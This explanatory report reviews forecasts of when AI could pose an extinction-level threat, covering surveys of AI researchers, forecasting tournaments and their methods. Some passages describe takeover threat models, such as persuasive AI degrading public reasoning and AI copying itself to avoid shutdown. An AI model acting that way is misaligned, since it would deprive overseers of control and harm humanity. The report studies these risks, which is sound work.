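# Forecasting when AI could become an extinction-level threat, and why the estimates have shortened

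## What is being forecast: capability milestones, the point of no return and extinction

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as matching skilled people at most mental work or running AI research without human help. Governments, companies and researchers use timelines to judge how soon they need to act. Some of them care so much about the dates partly because AI might one day become able to kill everyone.

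Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living AI researchers, signed a public statement that ranks AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a danger to humanity, according to *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). Hinton has said he would tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes further and argues that extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods.

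Their view combines a claim about when companies will be able to build such AI with a claim about what would happen if they did, and each needs its own evidence. Someone could expect superintelligence in 2027 and think people will keep control of it, or expect it in 2060 and think it will kill everyone. Most published timelines give dates only for the arrival of a capability, not for extinction.

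### The milestones

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists six things people mean by "timeline": the time until someone develops a system with particular capabilities, until some effect occurs in the physical world, until the point of no return, until AI has taken over AI research, until AIs are visibly in charge, and until every human is dead. He adds that by late 2026 the word usually refers to some form of superintelligence.

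In roughly the order forecasters tend to expect, the main milestones are:

- Artificial general intelligence (AGI): AI about as capable as skilled people across most cognitive work. Definitions vary a good deal.
- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI): the researcher surveys' term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The same surveys also use full automation of labour (FAOL), the point when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.
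- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Superintelligence: AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- The point of no return: the moment after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.
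- Visible takeover: AIs hold power, and everyone can see it.
- Extinction: nobody is left alive.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, uses SAR and TED-AI as milestones. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines "much better than the best humans", the standard for superintelligence, as a lead over the best humans that is twice their lead over the median professional.

AGI is the most loosely defined of these terms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, sets out eight ways of defining it. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Another approach scores models on ten domains of human cognition, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 57%. Google DeepMind's scale puts frontier language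 models at its first level, "Emerging AGI", according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which calls the concept of AGI contested and not merely immature. An article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that current frontier models already qualify as AGI.

In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord defends the use of vague terms such as AGI. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers cannot say at which step they enter it, but from the valley they can still sensibly plan for being inside. He concedes that the concept becomes less useful as AGI gets closer, and he thinks this blurring has already begun.

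Two forecasts of "human-level AI" may be decades apart because they define the term differently, even if the forecasters agree about what will happen. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL), when they can do every job. Yet a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job as well.

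### Why the dates differ, and why the order can change

Even with a fixed definition, a capability can exist for some time before it has large effects. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that made it. Then businesses and the public use it. Finally, the effects show up in productivity, labour markets or the balance of power between states. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across whole sectors took two to four decades to appear. Those lags are a weak guide to AI because software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

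The first stage deserves the most attention for extinction risk, because a system could be dangerous inside the laboratory, or after being stolen, well before it changes the economy.

Several of the later capability milestones could fall close together, because AI that can do AI research may speed up the work that produces better AI. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the full automation of coding within a year, and a 60% chance that it would follow within three years. In some of the project's simulations, the acceleration dies down and superintelligence arrives only after more computing power becomes available.

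The milestones also do not have to come in the listed order. A system with serious gaps in its abilities could still be very good at breaking into computers, designing pathogens or manipulating people. A critic of the researcher surveys has objected that AI could kill everyone without anyone ever observing HLMI or FAOL. On this view, the surveys' dates provide little information about the danger. The objection is logically sound, because neither milestone is by definition a precondition for catastrophe. How likely a catastrophe is before either milestone is a separate question, which depends on what an attack on all of humanity would require.

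Readers of Ord's essay argued over a similar problem, because he had treated three signs of transformation as roughly one threshold: AI could take over if its goals conflicted with ours, half of all people are permanently unemployable, and technological progress has doubled in speed. In the discussion thread *broad timelines*, one commenter thought the ability to take over might come years after the other two, because AI could do most paid work while still lacking something in its thinking. Another replied that by then a huge fleet of AIs would already be doing AI research, with conceptual work perhaps a hundred times faster than now, so vastly superhuman AI would follow almost at once. They disagreed about whether AI can do most of the economy's work and still be poor at original research, and the first commenter became less certain after the reply.

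### The point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people who want to prevent a takeover should care most about the date after which they can no longer prevent it. He gave three examples in which that date comes before any AI holds political power.

In one example, a company has a superhuman system that it still keeps confined. Nobody knows how to align it (make it pursue the goals its makers intend), rivals will soon build their own, and there is no time left to convince them of the risk. An AI takeover might still take years, but the outcome is settled. In another, many weak and narrow AIs are spread through the economy and are so profitable that nobody can muster the political support to slow AI development. The last example requires only persuasive AI, which has damaged public reasoning so badly that governments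 and AI projects can no longer take the risk seriously.

The point of no return may not fall on a single day. Kokotajlo allowed that control could be lost over several years and that the process might already have begun. Mowshowitz also expects a gradual loss but still finds it useful to speak of a point. The concept is useful even without a precise date because it marks the deadline for prevention. A plan that produces results only after that deadline is worthless, even if the results come well before any visible harm.

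Forecasts of losing control also differ from forecasts of extinction. Kokotajlo thinks that unless AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control within a couple of years, but he does not think it likely that everyone will be dead by then. He made this distinction in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) to correct the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had introduced him as someone who believes AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years.

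### The extinction-level threshold

The extinction-level threshold is the point at which AI systems could, under the conditions at the time, cause human extinction if they or their users tried to. AI could cross this threshold without anyone dying. Because the threshold depends on conditions, a system that is below it in a world with strong defences might be above it in a world where AI runs laboratories, factories and armies.

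The threshold and the point of no return can come in either order. People might have AI capable of killing everyone and still keep firm control of it. In Kokotajlo's persuasion example, the point of no return comes first, and people lose the chance to prevent disaster while AI still lacks most of the abilities it would need to cause one.

Almost no one forecasts this threshold directly. A few forecasts come near it, and each misses in its own way.

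Ord's forecast comes closest to dating the threat. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away, for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. But taking over is not the same as causing extinction, and his milestone also requires the faster progress.

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview published on 16 November (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed without precautions. A takeover might leave most people alive, so this is not an estimate of extinction risk. His figure takes into account both whether AIs would try to take over and whether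 they could.

The closest forecast from a panel is about mass deaths. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The median expert said 5% by 2050 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 1% if it is slow. Extinction would be far harder to cause than the death of a tenth of humanity, and these figures are again probabilities of an event.

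So the dates for AGI, automated research and superintelligence have to serve as proxies for the date when AI could become an extinction-level threat. Estimating that date from them requires further argument about what harm such systems could do in the physical world, whether they or their users would try to do it, and whether anyone could stop them.

### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast spreads probability over many years. Survey respondents typically give a few probabilities and dates, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by another. Analysts then fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, stresses that both steps involve judgement.

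The median date is the year by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached. It often differs from the mode, the single most likely year. As of March 2026, Kokotajlo's probability curve for TED-AI peaked in 2028, but he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Someone who heard only "2030" might have assumed he meant within a year or so of that date. The early tail is the part of the curve covering the next few years, and it can be sizeable even when the median is far off.

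Forecasts also come with conditions. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) assumes no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown by governments or AI companies, and no serious disruption to supply chains. If governments do slow development and the predicted milestone is not reached by the forecast date, that does not show that the forecast was wrong, because one of its conditions was not met.

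Some conditions are easier to miss. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts answered in April and May 2026. Their definition of AGI was demanding: a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave 2050, but only on the assumption that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so the median without the assumption would fall somewhat later. (The sum is rough, since the two medians may belong to different people.)

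Forecasters who give the same median date can still disagree widely about the chance of an early arrival. In an invented example, Anna and Ben both give 2040 as their median date for superintelligence at the end of 2026, but Anna sees a 2% chance that it arrives within three years and Ben sees a 20% chance. Both think that superintelligence arriving that soon would carry a 25% chance of extinction, because nobody would be ready, and that any later arrival would carry a 10% chance.

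| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence by the end of 2029 | 2% | 20% |
| Superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 | 48% | 30% |
| Extinction risk from an arrival by the end of 2029 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Extinction risk from an arrival from 2030 to 2040 | 4.8% | 3% |
| Total from arrivals up to 2040 | 5.3% | 8% |

Anna and Ben agree on the median, but Ben's near-term risk is ten times Anna's. His total is higher only because of the assumption that an early arrival is more dangerous; with the same 10% throughout, both totals would be 5%. That assumption has some support in the written reasons that the Forecasting Research Institute collected, where optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

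The chance of an early arrival matters because precautions against an arrival in 2028 have to start now, while those against an arrival in 2040 can wait for better evidence, and because extinction would leave nobody to learn from a mistake. Ord compares a government that plans only for late arrival to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because it probably won't. But he doesn't conclude that everyone should focus on the early years, since new research fields and institutions take a long time to build and could be very valuable if AI arrives late. He suspects that some people who work on AI risk are already betting too heavily on an early date.

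Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a late median forecast with a substantial early tail. In the November debate with Kokotajlo that Patel hosted, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, but he gave a 10–20% chance of a software intelligence explosion over the next three years. In such an explosion, AI accelerates progress by improving AI software, without needing more hardware. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Patel was surprised by how much they agreed on.

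In late 2026, informed people's forecasts ranged from 2027 to the middle of the century. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed the work. That spring, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts had put AGI at 2050. The difference in milestones explains part of the gap, but Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

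## Surveys of AI researchers since 2012

Surveys give the longest record of what people in the field expect. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports one of the first, a survey of 170 people in 2012 and 2013: attendees of conferences on AGI and on the philosophy of AI, members of the Greek AI association, and some of the hundred most-cited authors in the field. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

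Most of the later evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts has led four times. Her team writes to researchers who have recently published at leading machine learning venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the 2016 round, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) cover the next two. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey but reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI, so their figures are not directly comparable with the others.

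| Survey | Respondents (response rate) | Definition of HLMI | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation of labour (FAOL) | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | Machines can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human | 2040–2050 | Not asked | About 1 in 3 for "bad" or "extremely bad" (mean) |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 (21%) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 | About 2138 | 5% |
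| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 (17%) | Machines do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker | 2060 | Not comparable | 2% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 (17%) | As in 2016 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | As in 2016 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. In the next survey, little more than a year later, it moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier. Researchers also gave earlier dates for most of the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, which probably explains much of the change. The questions were almost identical, so their wording cannot explain it. But the later survey recruited researchers from six publication venues instead of two, so part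 of the shift may come from asking different people. The FAOL date is also noisy, having moved about 26 years later between 2016 and 2022.

In 2022 AI Impacts also asked what had driven progress over the previous decade. The median respondent thought AI would have advanced 60% less if the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20, 35% less with half the funding, and 25% less with half as many researchers.

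A fourth round followed in December 2024, with 1,580 respondents, and Grace's team published the results 21 months later, in September 2026. The full title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### How thousands of answers become one date

In 2023, half of the people who received the HLMI question estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both versions gave three points per person on a graph of probability against time.

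The analysts then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, using a family of curves called the gamma distribution. Write Fᵢ(t) for the resulting estimate of person i's probability that the milestone has arrived by year t. To combine N people, the analysts averaged their curves year by year:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. It is possible that no respondent named that year.

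Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much these steps matter and found that curve fitting had little effect. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually cannot pass through all three of a person's points, and some of the fits were bad. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Even so, the combined forecast barely changed when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that matched every point exactly.

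The method of averaging matters more. Suppose five researchers put the chance of full automation by 2040 at 0%, 0%, 5%, 60% and 90%. The mean is 31% and the median is 5%. The real FAOL answers for 2040 and 2060 are similarly lopsided, with a large majority giving very low probabilities and a minority giving high ones. For 2080 and 2100, the answers formed two big clusters, one near zero and the other near certainty, so few respondents gave an answer close to the combined figure of about 50%.

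Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would give a useless result. Among people who named a year for a 50% chance of FAOL, the median answer was 70 years away, but the mean was about 784,000 years away because a few people entered enormous numbers.

Adamczewski's preferred forecast takes the median probability for each year and weights the HLMI and FAOL answers equally. The table compares it with the original method, which gives him a FAOL median of 2110 instead of the published 2116.

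| | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 50% date of 2073 is later than 2047 mainly because it includes the FAOL answers. When HLMI and FAOL are taken separately, their 50% dates are about the same whether the answers are combined by mean or median. Switching from mean to median changes the two ends of the curve most. Under the mean, a minority who think full automation is centuries away can keep the FAOL curve below 80% until 2843. A minority who expect it soon similarly raises the early part of the curve, but has much less influence under the median.

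Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better choice. The mean can be read as the probability you would hold if you picked one respondent at random and believed them. It seems more useful for a danger that might arrive early, because it still counts the warnings of a minority, though it also counts careless answers. The mean is also insensitive to how small a small probability is. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the mean is 5.5%; if the second person says 0.1% instead, it only falls to 5.05%.

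A single date does not show how much respondents disagree, whichever method analysts use. When Adamczewski combined the two questions, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%.

### Tasks, occupations and other effects of wording

The forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are nearly 70 years apart, even though machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. This gap is the clearest sign that the dates depend on how the question is asked.

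Sarma and colleagues treat FAOL as a matter of economic deployment, which would explain a long delay between HLMI and FAOL. But the definitions of both milestones included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", though respondents may have thought about adoption anyway. Also, only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and respondents reached the FAOL question after estimating dates for several occupations. One guess, which the survey data do not settle, is that thinking about what a surgeon or a truck driver does all day makes full automation harder to imagine than just reading the phrase "every task" does.

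In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz objected that 2047 and 2116 make no sense together, and that 2116 is therefore useful only for comparison with earlier years. That seems right about 2116, but the inconsistency should also lower confidence in 2047. Researchers who cite the survey have mostly ignored this problem. Adamczewski looked at 20 works citing the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

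Forecasts also depend on whether the survey asks for a year or a probability. The median respondent asked for a year put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away, in 2043. The median respondent asked for probabilities gave HLMI only a 30% chance within 20 years, and a 50% chance within 40 years, by 2063. Grace's team assigned people to the two versions at random, so the 20-year difference comes from the form of the question. This difference is larger than the whole shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

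The same thing happened with narrower questions. Respondents asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 gave a median of 50%. Of those asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

None of this undermines the trend between surveys, because Grace's team has asked every version of the question in almost the same words each time. But the statement "AI researchers expect human-level AI in 2047" is far more precise than the answers support. The same survey could have produced a date in the 2040s, the 2060s or the next century, depending on the version of the question.

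### Who answers

In 2023 Grace's team found email addresses for 20,066 authors. Of these addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people replied. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who are not worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently.

Grace replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She argued that a response rate of 15% is not unusual for a survey this large, and that a similar-sized survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a rate of only 4%. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Everyone was offered $50, which gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part. Of those who started, 95% finished, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction.

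Only about 10% of respondents described the social impact of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest. Those who had given it little or very little thought put the median chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, the same as respondents overall. This is her best evidence that a surge of worried activists did not produce the 5% figure.

This reply is weaker against the opposite possibility, that dismissive researchers stayed away. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome from HLMI. If researchers who would have answered below 5% were about 27% less likely to take part than the rest, the true median would be under 5%. Gaps that large did occur for other groups, with women taking part at about 66% of the overall rate and authors with more than 1,000 citations at 69%. There is no direct evidence that so many dismissive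 researchers stayed away, and even if they did, a large minority of the field would still put the chance at 5% or more.

People who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and they expected HLMI earlier than others. AI Impacts concludes that a perfectly representative sample would give slightly earlier dates and higher risks.

Seniority made little difference to views on risk. AI Impacts reported that 56.3% of researchers with more than 10,000 citations gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, as did 48% of those who had spent 20 years or more in their field.

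### Whether machine learning researchers can forecast AI

Even a perfect sample would only show what AI researchers think, and someone can publish a good paper on image recognition without being skilled at forecasting AI progress into the 2040s. Sarma and colleagues point out that experts have no track record on AGI, so nobody can check how well their probabilities match reality. They add that people who choose to work in a field may be more optimistic about it than others.

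In December 2024 the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. This long-range forecast already looks far too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, wrote that AI seemed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Even a 28-year miss would not prove that the HLMI date is too late by a similar amount, since mathematics suits AI unusually well because a proof is either right or wrong. But AI's progress in mathematics shows that a large group of specialists can be very wrong about their own subject less than two years ahead.

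Grace, of AI Impacts, accepts that the answers change with the wording of the questions, and that respondents disagree so much that the average individual must be fairly inaccurate. She gives two reasons for collecting the forecasts anyway. First, people used to say that nobody who works on AI worries about it destroying humanity, and the surveys show that this is false. Second, governments deciding whether to regulate AI are already relying on some guess about the future, so without a trustworthy model they may as well use the guesses of thousands of informed people.

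Her first reason is much stronger than her second. Researchers know what they believe, so a survey of them is good evidence of how common a worry is among them, but weaker evidence of when something will happen. The direction of change may be more reliable than the dates, because it does not depend on which wording is right. The move from 2060 to 2047 shows that many specialists found recent progress faster than they had expected.

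### What researchers say about extinction

AI Impacts has asked about the worst outcomes in several ways. In 2023 nearly everyone who took part answered a general question about the long-run effects of HLMI and one of three more specific questions about extinction. AI Impacts reports these results:

| Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| The long-run impact of HLMI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming HLMI exists at some point | 5% | 9% |
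| AI advances cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or such a loss of power | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause extinction or such a loss of power within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because some respondents gave very high numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In 2022, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at zero.

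In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that 68% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

The median probability given for extinction through loss of control of AI is twice the median for extinction caused by AI in any way. This is inconsistent, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction and so cannot be the more likely of the two. When the pattern first appeared in 2022, AI Impacts suggested that it could be due to chance, since different people answered each version, or to the known tendency to judge a detailed story more probable than a vague one. The pattern appeared again in 2023 with a much larger sample, which makes chance less likely. A difference between 5% and 10% on these questions may therefore reflect the wording as much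 as any belief about the risk.

A more serious worry is that people say 5% when they mean something tiny. In a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues, one group of respondents saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those given with the usual wording. AI Impacts replies that only one experiment has found this effect, and that a person who believes the risk is minuscule would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and they can hardly all have meant a minuscule chance. People who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or slightly higher numbers than those who had not, so more thought does not seem to lower the estimates. The reply is persuasive for people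 who answered 10% or 50%, but less so for those who answered 5%, whose answers determine the median.

It is also unclear how much of the risk is literal extinction. Three of the four questions include a permanent loss of human power, and the other gives extinction only as an example. Grace thinks the share of literal extinction may be low, because some respondents mentioned other disasters in their comments, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those.

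Researchers' estimates of risk did not rise as their forecast dates for HLMI moved earlier. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the mean fell from 14% to 9% between the last two surveys, while the HLMI date moved 13 years closer. Support for safety work did grow. In 2016, just under half of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. The share was 68% in the 2019 survey, according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and 70% in 2023. Opinion on the pace of AI may also have shifted. In 2023, about 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though the question was different.

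The researchers' answers about extinction give the probability that it happens, not the date when AI could cause it. A researcher who says 10% might think that AI will certainly be able to kill everyone by 2035 but will probably never try. Another might say 10% because AI probably won't have the ability this century, but would use it if it did. Their answers would look the same in the data, even though they would disagree about how soon the world needs defences. Even the question with a 100-year limit cannot separate them. It would also be wrong to combine the 5% with the 2047 date to get a 5% risk in 2047, because the questions about HLMI's effects cover the whole future after it arrives.

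The survey questions about what happens after HLMI are more relevant to the extinction-level threshold. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines vastly better than humans at all professions would exist within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Only 29% thought it likely that AI doing nearly all research would create a feedback loop that made technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Lifland, by contrast, gave a 60% chance of superintelligence within three years of full coding automation, a lower bar than HLMI. Most of the surveyed researchers apparently expect a long interval between human-level and vastly superhuman machines. If they are right, there would be more time to notice the danger and respond.

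## Forecasting tournaments and panels, and how their predictions turned out

Organisers of forecasting tournaments reward accuracy with money or a place in a public ranking, whereas surveys of AI researchers offer no reward for being right. The organisers ask questions that will have a clear answer by a fixed date and score every forecast once the answer is known. One common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gave an event a 90% chance gets a penalty of 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and people do best on average by stating what they really believe. Some organisers also ask the same people the same question again later, which shows whether individuals have changed their minds.

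Superforecasters are people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments, mostly on politics and economics. That record covers events up to about two years away. There is little evidence that their skill carries over to technical subjects or to forecasts for 2060.

Ordinary scoring can't usefully reward forecasts of extinction by 2100, because the result is too far off and nobody would be alive to collect a prize if extinction happened. Organisers have therefore tried "reciprocal scoring", in which they pay people to predict what other forecasters will say. This works if well-informed groups tend to be right, but a forecaster can also score well by knowing the conventional view.

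### The 2022 persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war or existential risk in general. Participants refined their forecasts in teams over four stages and wrote out their reasons. They could earn bonuses for persuading others and for predicting other people's forecasts, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

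The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38%, according to the institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger. Their dates for AI, which come from Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, also differed:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
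|---|---|---|
| 50% date for "advanced AI" (90% interval) | 2060 (2035–2120) | 2046 (2029–2100) |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom says AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| The same by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| The same by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |

"Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass for human in a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it, answer questions in many fields of expertise, solve interview-style programming problems, and learn a classic video game within 100 hours of play. Only nine AI experts gave a date for it, and only five answered the question about Bostrom, so the figures in their column could easily have been different with other experts.

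The superforecasters' estimate of extinction was low only partly because they expected AGI to arrive late. When they assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their estimate more than quadrupled, but only to roughly 2%. Most of them apparently thought that humanity would very probably survive even if AGI arrived early.

Their long-range forecasts were also inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, which paid nothing for accuracy, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because the period to 2100 includes all the years up to 2070. The AI experts were even less consistent, giving 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100.

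### Why neither side moved

After four months of discussion, hardly any participants had changed their minds, despite financial rewards for changing minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially, but less so if people look for support for their existing views when there is no danger of an embarrassing result. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried other people were. The same explanation could apply to the superforecasters, though, since they also face no danger of embarrassment over their forecasts for 2100.

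Participants have offered more mundane reasons. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies in the comment threads, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Of the experts, 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. The experts who stayed may therefore have been more worried than experts in general.

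In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group, chosen because they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls between 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100, and the median worried expert gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the attention AI risk had received since GPT-4, not to anything the sceptics had said.

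The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so their disagreement probably didn't come from misunderstanding. They also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers ought to change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them, because each side already half expected what the other side's view predicted.

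Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed more about how much longer AI would take to far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every last person would stay difficult, and how well society would respond. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the worried participants and 2450 among the sceptics.

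The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continent. A benchmark result in 2027 could not refute either of these underlying views.

Not all skilled forecasters side with the sceptics. Samotsvety, a team with an exceptional record that has studied AI more closely than most superforecasters, gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and in January 2023 gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. A takeover is not the same as extinction, and the team's members probably joined partly because they already thought AI was important. Still, people with strong records on political questions can clearly reach different conclusions about AI.

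### Metaculus since 2020

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it at any time. It scores the forecasters and combines their answers into a community prediction. It has two main questions about AGI, with very different definitions, though people often quote its "AGI date" as if there were only one.

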